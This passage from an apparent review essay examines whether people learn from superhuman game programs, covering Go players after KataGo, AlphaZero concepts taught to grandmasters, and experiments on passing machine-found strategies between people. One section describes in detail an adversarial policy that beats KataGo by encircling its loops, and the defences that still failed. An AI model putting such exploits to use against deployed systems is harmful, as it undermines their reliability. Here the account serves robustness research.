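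This is a good objection, and it weakens nearly all the tests, because they assume that players would have to memorise the whole board. The remaining evidence is how far into the game the improvement continues. Shin, Kim and Kim found improvement in each player's first 50 moves, which takes a game to about move 100. By then the corner sequences are usually over and fights have begun to link the corners with the centre. According to tuesdaybornwhale, the improvement stops at move 60, before the important part, and so professionals have merely copied patterns, but he seems to have misread the count, which numbers each player's moves separately.

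They found no improvement from each player's 51st move to the 140th. In a later analysis, Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of the game, counting both players, and found gains only up to move 50. Going by these two studies, the improvement ended somewhere between move 50 and move 100 of a professional game, which lasts about 216 moves on average.

The study by Choi and colleagues allows a rough check. Younger players improved more than older ones, by an average of 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If the young had gained nothing extra after move 30, the second figure would have been about 0.034. The difference implies an extra gain of roughly 0.02 points a move from moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the opening effect. This calculation assumes that every game lasts at least 180 moves, and it concerns only the gap between young and old,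 but it also points to a large gain in the opening and a small one afterwards.

Part of the decline may come from measuring errors by how much they lower a player's chance of winning. White receives points, called komi, for moving second. tuesdaybornwhale points out that on an empty board his computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5. So a one-point error can lower a player's chance of winning by over ten percentage points in an even game, but barely change it in a game that one side has practically won. He regards comparisons within the same stage of the game as sound, but they could also miss some real improvement. If better openings now bring players to the middle game on more equal terms, the same errors there lower winning chances more than they used to, so the measure could stay flat even if players have improved.

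Game results offer another test, because players shouldn't win many more games by memorising an opening they can't follow up. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other differences, they estimate the gain at 2.4 percentage points, with better opening moves accounting for about a fifth of it.

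Players can also understand what they have memorised. Nordic Go Dojo's *How should we learn from the AI?* describes a familiar experiment in which strong players remember realistic positions far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the stones have no sensible arrangement. They remember meaningful combinations of stones, which requires understanding what the stones are doing. Professionals also learned at least one general idea from the programs that they can put into words. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that people had expected to copy new patterns, but the real lesson was that a player can break off any pattern partway through and play elsewhere if the rest of the board calls for it. Someone who has only memorised sequences can't use that advice, because it requires judging when a sequence no longer matters.

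The view that players only memorized the machines' moves is therefore about half right. Most of the measured gain came in the part of the game where memory helps most, and by 2020 nobody had found a gain in the second half of the game. But the improvement continued after the corner sequences ended, at least in the Korean games, and was reflected to some extent in who won.

### Playing more alike

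If everyone learns from the same few programs, their games may become similar. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight alternating moves in a corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, each year's four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. After the programs appeared, their share rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played before reached 18.7%.

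The strongest players converged the most. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their moves, only very good players can grasp why a pattern works and how to continue from it. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if the best players had just spent more time memorising. It is more telling that players now spend less time on these patterns and more on the later stages, where they can no longer rely on preparation. They can save their thinking for positions that nobody has shown them, which may be as useful as the patterns.

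The disruption looks smaller over a longer period. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a 2026 paper, compares the change with four centuries of recorded games and describes the programs' effect on openings as modest and short-lived. The diversity of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining as many small communities of players merged into a few large ones. These results are compatible, because a count of corner patterns since 2003 can jump while the variety of whole openings follows a much older trend.

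*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures "strategic tension" across the whole board. It uses a matrix that records how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another. The tension is the matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which is high when many parts are closely linked. Professionals who have learned from the programs sustain more tension than earlier generations did, and the programs show about as much or slightly more. Beginners' scrappy local fights also produce a lot of tension, so a high value does not in itself indicate skill. But professionals who had only memorised corner sequences would have little reason to keep so many parts of the board linked, so the finding is some evidence that they learned more than that. The higher tension could also be a side effect of the new openings, if those lead to more entangled positions.

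### Two stones behind

Go players express a difference in strength as a number of handicap stones. The weaker player takes Black and puts these extra stones on the board before White's first move. Two stones are worth about 18 points at the start of a game.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played KataGo three times with a two-stone handicap and won 2–1. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose the handicap himself, because he thought that people cannot beat a program in an even game and that three stones would favour him. He lost the first game, in which KataGo used its second move to approach his corner stone from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month's preparation useless.

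In the second game, KataGo entered one of the longest joseki of the AI era, and Shin steered it into a complicated version that filled a quarter of the board in 53 moves, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Morse says that people still make mistakes in this sequence after years of study. Shin, who had memorized KataGo's own answers, made none. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that at move 102 he cut a large white group in two and started a fight, although he had promised beforehand to avoid fighting. He could not have prepared for this fight, but he won it and went on to win the game by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5.

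The conditions favoured Shin, who had five hours for each game. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse believes the organisers had also turned down the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. In casual games at a minute a move, he says, the Chinese program FineArt gives professionals two stones and beats them about 90% of the time. Before the match, some analysts thought even six stones might be necessary, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin would not say he could beat KataGo consistently with two. So the best human player is about two stones weaker than the program when he has plenty of time and it has little, and the gap is probably larger otherwise.

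The commentator Park Jung-sang, who holds the highest professional rank, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from the programs, even a game with a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. If he is right, that learning is worth at least a stone, but this is an expert's impression, and nobody has measured the gain.

Morse thinks Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, and that the remaining gap comes from judging the positions at the end of those variations. One line might leave Shin ahead by about nine points and another by about seven, in two completely different positions, and he would have no reliable way to tell which was which. KataGo's network makes that judgement at once, by combining information from the whole board into a single estimate. If Morse is right, professionals have had the most trouble acquiring the part of the programs'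 skill that is stored in the network's numbers. By the time of the match, researchers had already looked for ideas inside a chess network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

### A trick that beats KataGo

In one case an amateur learned a machine's discovery well enough to beat a superhuman program with it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe the discovery, a weakness in KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though ordinary amateurs could beat it.

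The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of his stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. He then surrounds the loop from outside and slowly fills the empty points next to it, playing elsewhere on the board in between. A person would notice the danger and rescue the loop. KataGo evaluates the loop as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses the whole chain and usually the game.

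Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an American amateur one level below the top rank, studied the attacking program's games until he understood its method. He then played KataGo without computer assistance and won 14 games out of 15. He also used the method to beat Leela Zero. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won just a few per cent of its games against Leela Zero, so Pelrine had taken the method further than the program that found it. He told the Financial Times that the method was not trivial but not very difficult, and that a player of intermediate strength could use it.

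Pelrine met all the standards set for the other cases. He learned the strategy from examples, used it in new positions and against a new opponent, and explained it to others. His task was easier because the discovery was a single idea that fits into a paragraph, and because he was a researcher who knew how such programs work. However, players can learn very little about good Go from the strategy, and it would fail against any competent human opponent.

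KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that contained such loops. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A newly trained attacker still beat this version of KataGo in 91% of games. The second defence trained attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds, and the final attacker won 81%. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness, and the attacker won 78%. The defences often stopped the attacks that the programs had met in training, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same loop. Pelrine had learned what these variations have in common from a collection of game records, while the defended programs still lost to new variations after training on far more examples.

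## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to four grandmasters

The program that beat KataGo used one trick in nearly every game, which gave Kellin Pelrine a good chance of spotting it. AlphaZero's chess games are harder to learn from, because a grandmaster might play most of the moves anyway, and two strange moves may have nothing in common. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford therefore tried to extract individual ideas from AlphaZero's network and teach them to four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) first described the experiment, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version.

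### What players found in the games

Ordinary study of AlphaZero's games had already produced some results. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed the plans that recur in those games. One of these plans, which Schut and colleagues mention, is the advance of the rook's pawn, which starts on the edge of the board. Teachers discourage beginners from moving this pawn early because doing so brings no piece into play. AlphaZero often pushed it towards the enemy king. A white pawn that reaches h6 controls g7, next to a king that has castled to g8, and Black can find it hard to remove.

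A player can state this plan in a sentence and try it in positions AlphaZero never reached, so people could clearly learn something from the games alone. It is harder to say how many did, and Schut and colleagues describe the research on whether players adopted AlphaZero's ideas as preliminary. A rise in rook's pawn advances wouldn't show that players learned the plan from AlphaZero's games, because they may have picked it up from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design. Players have been able to run Leela since 2018, whereas DeepMind has not released AlphaZero.

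### Human ideas inside the network

AlphaZero trained without human games, so its network might have contained nothing that a chess player would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether it contained ideas people already had. They wrote a formula for each idea, or borrowed one from the chess program Stockfish. One formula measured how safe a king is, and another recorded whether a player still had both bishops. They computed these values for up to 100,000 positions from human games, and recorded AlphaZero's internal activity on the same positions, which is the list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Then they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict each formula's value, and tested the predictions on other positions.

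Many of the predictions were good. They were much poorer for an untrained network, so the information must have come from self-play. The ideas also appeared in an order that a chess teacher would find familiar. Early in training, the network's forecasts depended mainly on which pieces each side had, while king safety and mobility mattered more later. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and world champion from 2000 to 2007, saw much the same sequence when he compared games between earlier and later versions, before he had seen the other results.

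This method can find only ideas for which somebody has a formula. In many cases the predictions stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers, so the later layers were either choosing a move or computing something the team had no formula for. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activity at first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely and then less closely, possibly because it had developed a better measure of its own.

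But a network's preferences are not always worth learning, because some are accidents of training. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative a probability between 85% and 90%.

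### Finding an idea without a name for it

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search to find ideas that nobody had written a formula for. When the search ranks one line of play above another, there is usually a reason. The higher-ranked line may lead to more active pieces, for example, or avoid a weakness. The researchers assumed that such a reason corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they call a concept vector.

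Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activity of one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activity after *t* moves of a worse line. The researchers look for a list of weights, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *v* · *z* means multiplying each number in the activity by its weight and adding the results. Of all the lists that satisfy this, they take the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. (A list of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a working program needs some further requirement to exclude it.)

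Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 and 1, so they satisfy the condition. The weights (3, 1, 0) also satisfy it, giving 11 and 7, but the 3 doesn't help distinguish the lines because the first number is the same in both. Choosing the smallest weights removes the 3. The remaining weights should capture close to the least information needed to tell the good line from the bad one.

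The layer that yielded most of the published examples has 16,384 numbers, so a vast number of vectors would fit a single pair of lines. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding worse lines that branch off from the preferred line a move or two later. They skipped pairs that the search had rated about equal, because AlphaZero might have had no reason to choose one over the other. If the preferred line avoided something, they reversed the inequality.

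A vector found in one position is of interest only if it also fits others, so the researchers collected more positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher on that vector than a worse line at every step. These positions became the puzzles for that concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers drew on positions where the final AlphaZero preferred a different move from a version rated 75 points lower, which would score about 39% against it.

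The method assumes that each idea lies along a single direction. It would miss an idea that the network stores in a more complex form, and it could mistake two ideas that often occur together for one.

### Two filters

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching. The first filter kept a vector only if another network could learn from its puzzles. This student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of the vector's puzzles. The researchers trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

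Students learned a concept much faster from puzzles based on it than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Only 2.4% of the vectors remained after this stage.

The test puzzles were new to the students, so this was transfer. But the students had the same design as their teacher and would probably have reached the same ideas through more self-play, so their success is weak evidence about whether a person could learn them. Students trained on a concept's puzzles also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The puzzles were evidently good general practice as well as lessons in one idea, which matters for interpreting the grandmasters' scores.

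A network can learn an idea that grandmasters have used for a century, so the second filter compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and worked out the main directions of activity in each set. If human games supplied only the directions north and east, a vector pointing north-east could be built from them exactly, but one pointing partly upwards could not. The novelty score measures how much is left over:

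novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖²

The directions *hᵢ* come from human games and the directions *aᵢ* from AlphaZero's. The coefficients *β* and *γ* are chosen to rebuild *v* as closely as possible. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept more closely than those from human games. A vector passed if its score was positive for every number of directions the researchers used, with the same number taken from each set. This test removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

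At one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced activity that spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, so there was something extra for such vectors to describe. But the filter compares only what people have played, and a grandmaster may understand an idea yet avoid it because it seems too risky. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be closely related to familiar principles and new only in the kind of position where AlphaZero applies it.

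### The lesson

The four players were Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess. All had held or went on to hold a world title of some kind. Kramnik had already helped study AlphaZero, so at least one of them knew its style well.

Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, the players had two hours to choose moves and write down their thinking. In the second, they had one hour to go over the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and a few relevant alternatives. In the third, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. A player with 12 puzzles per phase therefore had an average of ten minutes for each attempt and five minutes to study each solution.

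The players got no explanation in words, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, a right move with wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
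| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Nearly half of the total gain came from one player who had solved none at first. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

### A bishop's detour

In one of the published puzzles, White is choosing his ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which developed the piece and helped to control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6. AlphaZero has in effect given Black an extra pawn move that leaves him worse off.

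The damage becomes clear a few moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures the black pawn left there. Black's remaining knight moves to g4, opening a line from his bishop to White's queen. Instead of saving the queen, White captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 takes that bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king so vulnerable, but would be losing if that pawn were still on h7.

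According to Schut and colleagues, the grandmaster missed the move by following principles that normally work. Players learn to develop their pieces and not to exchange a queen for less valuable pieces. Provoking a weakness is a well-known idea, and queen sacrifices are rare but familiar. But players usually give up the queen for an immediate gain, while White here continues developing his other pieces. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed assumptions about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

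Another explanation, from the Lichess blogger, is that players often know an idea and see it in the position but reject it because they overlook one critical move when calculating. In the detour to g5, for example, anyone who misses the queen sacrifice four moves later has less reason to want Black's pawn on h6. The blogger thinks the grandmasters may have missed such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, rather than because they lacked its concepts.

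This is a strong objection to treating the first-phase failures as proof that the players lacked knowledge. It explains their later improvement less well, since nobody gets much better at calculating in an hour. But AlphaZero's solutions could have shown the players which lines were worth calculating in their limited time, which would be useful learning even if they didn't grasp a new concept.

### Luck, practice or learning

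The players' improvement could have been luck. If each player had been equally likely to gain or lose, ignoring ties, all four would have gained one time in sixteen. Among the ten concepts whose scores changed, eight or more would have improved by chance about one time in eighteen. This second figure is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same answers.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error doesn't fit their published results. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which implies an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, not seven, so luck is still fairly unlikely but much harder to rule out than the published figure suggests.

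Schut and colleagues divided each concept's puzzles between the two tests at random, so the second test was not systematically easier. The players may still have improved through practice, because they all took the second test after several hours of working on unusual positions. The researchers describe no control group of players. Such a group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions between the tests, as some of the student networks did. The researchers could also have included puzzles in both tests from concepts that a player had not studied. If the player had improved equally on those, studying the particular concepts would have added nothing.

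The puzzles came from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, so the obvious move must often have been wrong. A player who noticed this in the second phase could have scored better in the third simply by distrusting their first choice. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. That is true, but one of these players solved none of the first 12 puzzles, so this habit was evidently not always enough.

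The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than quality of play, so a move nearly as good as AlphaZero's could count as a failure. This matters because a network's choice of move can be arbitrary, as it was in the Ruy Lopez. The researchers reduced the problem by leaving out lines that the search had rated about equal, but it would have been better to measure the loss in winning chances, as the Go studies did.

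### What the players could put into words

The players wrote about their thinking at every stage, and their comments show that they could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them. In another puzzle for the same concept as the bishop's detour, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster explained the queen's role on d2 and how it prepares the sacrifice, and called the sacrifice "not natural". In other comments, players praised an idea as very nice but hard to spot.

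These are explanations of individual positions. Nobody asked the players what the four puzzles for a concept had in common, and it isn't obvious that anyone could have said. The player who studied this concept went from none out of four to two out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often to improve the position of the pieces. They admit that the exact link between its puzzles is perhaps not clear. A map of its connections to human ideas also links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, both common in chess.

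This falls well short of John Nunn's account of queen against rook, which gave readers a plan they could use and pass on. Strong players often recognise things they cannot name, and the grandmasters may have learned to recognise something that the researchers could not name either. Their scores are modest evidence of transfer, but they do not show that anyone could explain AlphaZero's concepts to another person.

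Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and want a larger study. They suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why a natural move fails. The puzzles are public, so other researchers could already give them to two groups of strong players and teach only one group. AlphaZero's code and games are still private, so a team repeating the search for concepts would have to use a similar program, such as Leela Chess Zero.

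### Practising against chess computers

Most players never receive lessons drawn from a network's internal activity. They learn by playing against programs, and researchers have far more data on that. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games to find out what happened when the first chess computers went on sale. Western players could buy them from the late 1970s, but a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union (INSEAD Knowledge), where they became widely available only after the fall of the Iron Curtain. Gaessler and Piezunka could therefore compare players when only the West had the machines and again when both sides did.

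Players with access to the computers improved. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the machines substituting, at any hour, for good human training partners, who were scarce. An earlier version of the study, *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, also found that players with access to sufficiently strong computers used more varied moves and tried new strategies in important games. The comparison is valid only if the many other differences between Soviet and Western chess did not change at the same time.

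The home computers of the period were much weaker than the best players, so they can't have taught the top players superhuman ideas. People can therefore improve by practising with a machine without learning anything that only the machine had found, which is another reason to want a control group for the four grandmasters. Go professionals gained nothing measurable from a program of amateur strength, but they already had plenty of strong opponents, and many of the chess players presumably did not.

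The chess computers also did not make typically human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes. AlphaZero's lessons have the same limitation, because it trained to find the best move against an opponent as strong as itself. A tournament player sometimes wins with a slightly worse move that a particular opponent, tired and short of time, is likely to answer badly.

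## Experiments on teaching people strategies that machines found

The study of four grandmasters had no control group, so nobody can say how much of their improvement came from AlphaZero's ideas. Psychologists can make that comparison with simpler tasks and hundreds of paid volunteers. They can also calculate the best or nearly best strategy for a small task and score learners against it, rather than against a program's choices. But the strategies have to be simple enough to learn in minutes.

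### A solution that faded after two people

An idea found by a machine lasts longer if the people who learn it can pass it on. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested whether they can, using chains of eight players. Each player watched the previous player's solution to a puzzle and then attempted the same puzzle. The puzzle was a network of six nodes joined by arrows. Following an arrow gained 20 or 140 points or lost 20 or 100, and players had 15 seconds to choose the eight moves with the highest total. They could see the whole network, so the hard part was looking ahead.

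People tend to stop looking ahead when a move costs a lot. The researchers described this with a formula for the value a player gives to a move:

*Q* = *R* + (1 − *γ*) · *V*

*R* is the immediate gain or loss, *V* is the value of the best continuation, and *γ* is the share of that continuation the player ignores. In a pilot study, people's *γ* was about 0.45 after a loss of 100 and 0.20 after any other move. The researchers gave their algorithm the opposite bias, with a *γ* of 0.05 after a large loss and 0.50 otherwise. Suppose one move loses 100 and leads to a continuation worth 200, while another gains 20 and leads to one worth 60. The first move is better, with a total of 100 against 80. A typical person would rate the moves at 10 and 68 and choose the second, while the algorithm would rate them at 90 and 50 and choose the first.

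The algorithm played differently from people, but the researchers tuned it to play about as well overall. They used 800 networks, and on half of them the human habit led to worse results. Each network had one chain of eight people and another in which the algorithm took the second turn. The 177 participants played up to 80 networks each and did not know whether the previous player was a person.

On the networks where the human habit lowered scores, the person immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than would otherwise be expected. The next person gained about 13, which could have been chance, and later players gained nothing. People also copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from human players with equally good scores. They were probably reacting to the large losses in its solutions, because people in the all-human chains also copied less from solutions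 with large losses. It can't have been prejudice against machines, because they didn't know which solutions came from one.

### A strategy that lasted

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, used a similar puzzle with a different result. The networks had 12 points, players made ten moves, and they could see only the links leading from their current position. A player who always took the largest immediate gain could earn at most 2,000 points, by collecting 200 ten times. Links worth 400 lay in a part of the network that players could reach only by accepting three losses of 50. Going there at once could earn

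3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points

A small neural network discovered this strategy in about five minutes of training. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it. Another participant wrote that picking the negative options "makes no sense, after all."

The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained programs. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve a network, repeated the moves, tried the network themselves and compared the results. After doing this four times, they solved four new networks alone, and their solutions became lessons for the next generation.

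Of the first people who could learn from the programs, 90% chose a program to learn from. The strategy was still in use in the last generation in nine of the 15 mixed groups. The mixed groups scored about 405 points more per network than the all-human groups in the first generation of learners, and about 229 more in the last.

A group counted as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so not everyone in the nine groups had necessarily learned it. The learners' written descriptions are more informative. After the lessons, about 40% of learners in the mixed groups described taking losses on purpose, compared with 3% before the lessons and 2% in the all-human groups. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so learners had worked out the rule from the moves. One explained that taking losses on the first three moves makes it possible to earn 400 on each of the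 remaining seven. Learners in the mixed groups also used the strategy on new networks, and the control groups make it very unlikely that they would have found it through practice alone.

### Why the results differed

In the 2022 experiment, people could copy a path through one network, but that path was useless on the next. In the 2025 experiment, a single rule worked on every network, and learners saw it four times. The rule could also add as much as 650 points to a score of 2,000, which was enough to show up in average scores.

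The number of people who could preserve the strategy also mattered. Suppose a learner has a 40% chance of picking up a strategy from someone who knows it. In a chain with one person per generation, the chance that it survives through four learners is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%. If eight people each learn from someone who knows it, the chance that all eight fail is 0.6⁸, or about 2%. The real groups lost the strategy more often than in this example, perhaps because each learner could choose from only five players, and sometimes none of the five knew it.

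Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated the 2025 experiment on a computer. The programs' discovery lasted when learners copied the best player available, but not when they copied someone at random. The choice of teacher is therefore probably part of the explanation. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much it mattered, and nobody has rerun the 2022 chains with only the choice of teacher changed.

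The researchers also chose a task of intermediate difficulty for the 2025 experiment, so its strategy was not a random example of what machines discover. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, and they could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The trick that beats KataGo is probably of intermediate difficulty too, but a chess mate in 549 moves is far too hard. The experiment shows that people can preserve a discovery of the right difficulty, but it doesn't show how many discoveries are like that.

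Go professionals also have an advantage over the people in both experiments because they can return to the program every day. In a simulation that accompanied the 2022 experiment, players could sustain the improvement if they kept encountering algorithms throughout the chain.

### Tutors that correct how people plan

In the chain experiments, the learner had to work out what the machine was doing, but a tutor can point out each mistake as the learner makes it. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built such a tutor for a game in which players move a spider through a web in three steps and collect the reward at each point. The rewards are hidden, but before moving, a player can click to uncover any of them, paying $1 of game money for each. The researchers could therefore see how people planned as well as where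 they moved.

The first step gains or loses up to $4, the second up to $8, and the third either $24 or $48. The researchers' program calculated that the best strategy is to inspect the possible final points first and, if one is worth $48, go straight there. A path to $48 earns at least $48 − $4 − $8 = $36, which is also the most that a path to $24 can earn. Only another path to $48 could do better, and finding it would take more clicks than it is worth.

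For every click a player might make, the program also calculated the expected value of making it, given what the player already knew. After a poor choice, the tutor highlighted a better one and made the player wait for

2 + *a* · (value of the best choice − value of the player's choice) seconds

The constant *a* set the scale, so that a player who moved without planning had to wait 42 seconds. A second group got feedback only on their moves, such as "You should have moved left," and a third got none. After ten practice rounds, everyone played without help. In the table, 0 is the score from choosing paths at random and 100 is the score from the best strategy or a close approximation.

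| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three-step game | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Five-step flight planning, same day | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Three-step game with equal rewards at every step | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Planning a road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The first test had about 50 people in each group, and the flight-planning tests had about 100. Different people took the two flight tests, so the higher score a day later does not show that anyone improved overnight. What people learned lasted at least a day and carried over to a longer problem with a different story. Telling people which move they should have made did not help them in these tests, probably because the right move depends on where the rewards are, which changes each round.

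The road trip tested transfer to a task that looked quite different. Players typed city names into a search engine to find hotel prices. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, and prices varied most in those cities, so it made sense to check them first. Almost everyone who had worked with the tutor had learned to start from the end in the spider game, but they did so in only 46% of the road trips, compared with 39% for those without feedback. They scored slightly higher than the group without feedback, but not reliably higher than the group with feedback on moves. The researchers think transfer would be even weaker outside an experiment, since these players had reason to suspect that the two tasks were connected.

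In a further experiment, people who had learned the strategy kept using it where it had no particular advantage. This did them little harm, but they evidently had trouble recognising when the strategy was useful. A chess pupil has the same problem if they play the Greek gift, a bishop sacrifice against the castled king, whether or not a knight guards the king.

Calling this strategy a machine discovery is also generous, since people without feedback started from the end in 66% of test rounds. The game with equal rewards at every step is a better test because its best strategy is hard to find. People used something close to it 0.6% of the time without feedback and 17% of the time with the tutor. Scores still rose a good deal, so most players improved without adopting that strategy.

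*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) reports that in earlier experiments, watching videos of the best sequence of clicks worked as well as immediate feedback. The paper's own tutors also use demonstrations. Callaway and colleagues did not compare the two methods, but one of their results seems to conflict with this finding. After each mistake, they showed one group of about 100 people what the best strategy would have done, without imposing a waiting penalty. That group scored 72, no better than people without feedback, who scored 76. People who received both the information and the penalty scored 88. However, without the penalty the information stayed on the screen for only about a second. The penalty may have helped by discouraging mistakes, as Callaway and colleagues suppose, or just by giving people time to look at the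 correction. Videos also have the advantage of showing the whole plan in order.

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes another approach, in which a program converts the strategies into flowcharts. People could follow the flowcharts, which helped them adopt the strategies. But in the experiment that compared flowcharts with feedback on moves, participants had the flowchart beside them as they played, so they could have scored well without learning anything.

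### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

Brinkmann and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people would copy an algorithm more readily if it explained its reasoning. Some programs can do so because they learn explicit rules. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that the highest grade of machine learning, which he called "ultra-strong", should require a program to teach people what it had learned, as tested by whether they could then use it correctly.

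In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment to meet Michie's standard, though for a simple sorting task. Their program used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It learned a relational concept like "grandparent", which a rule can define as the parent of a parent. People could not reliably work out the concept from the examples alone, but those who read the program's rule could apply it to new cases.

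In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tried the same approach with a game. They began with noughts and crosses and found no consistent benefit. Most of the adults already played well, and the information overwhelmed the schoolchildren. They then disguised the game as one in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

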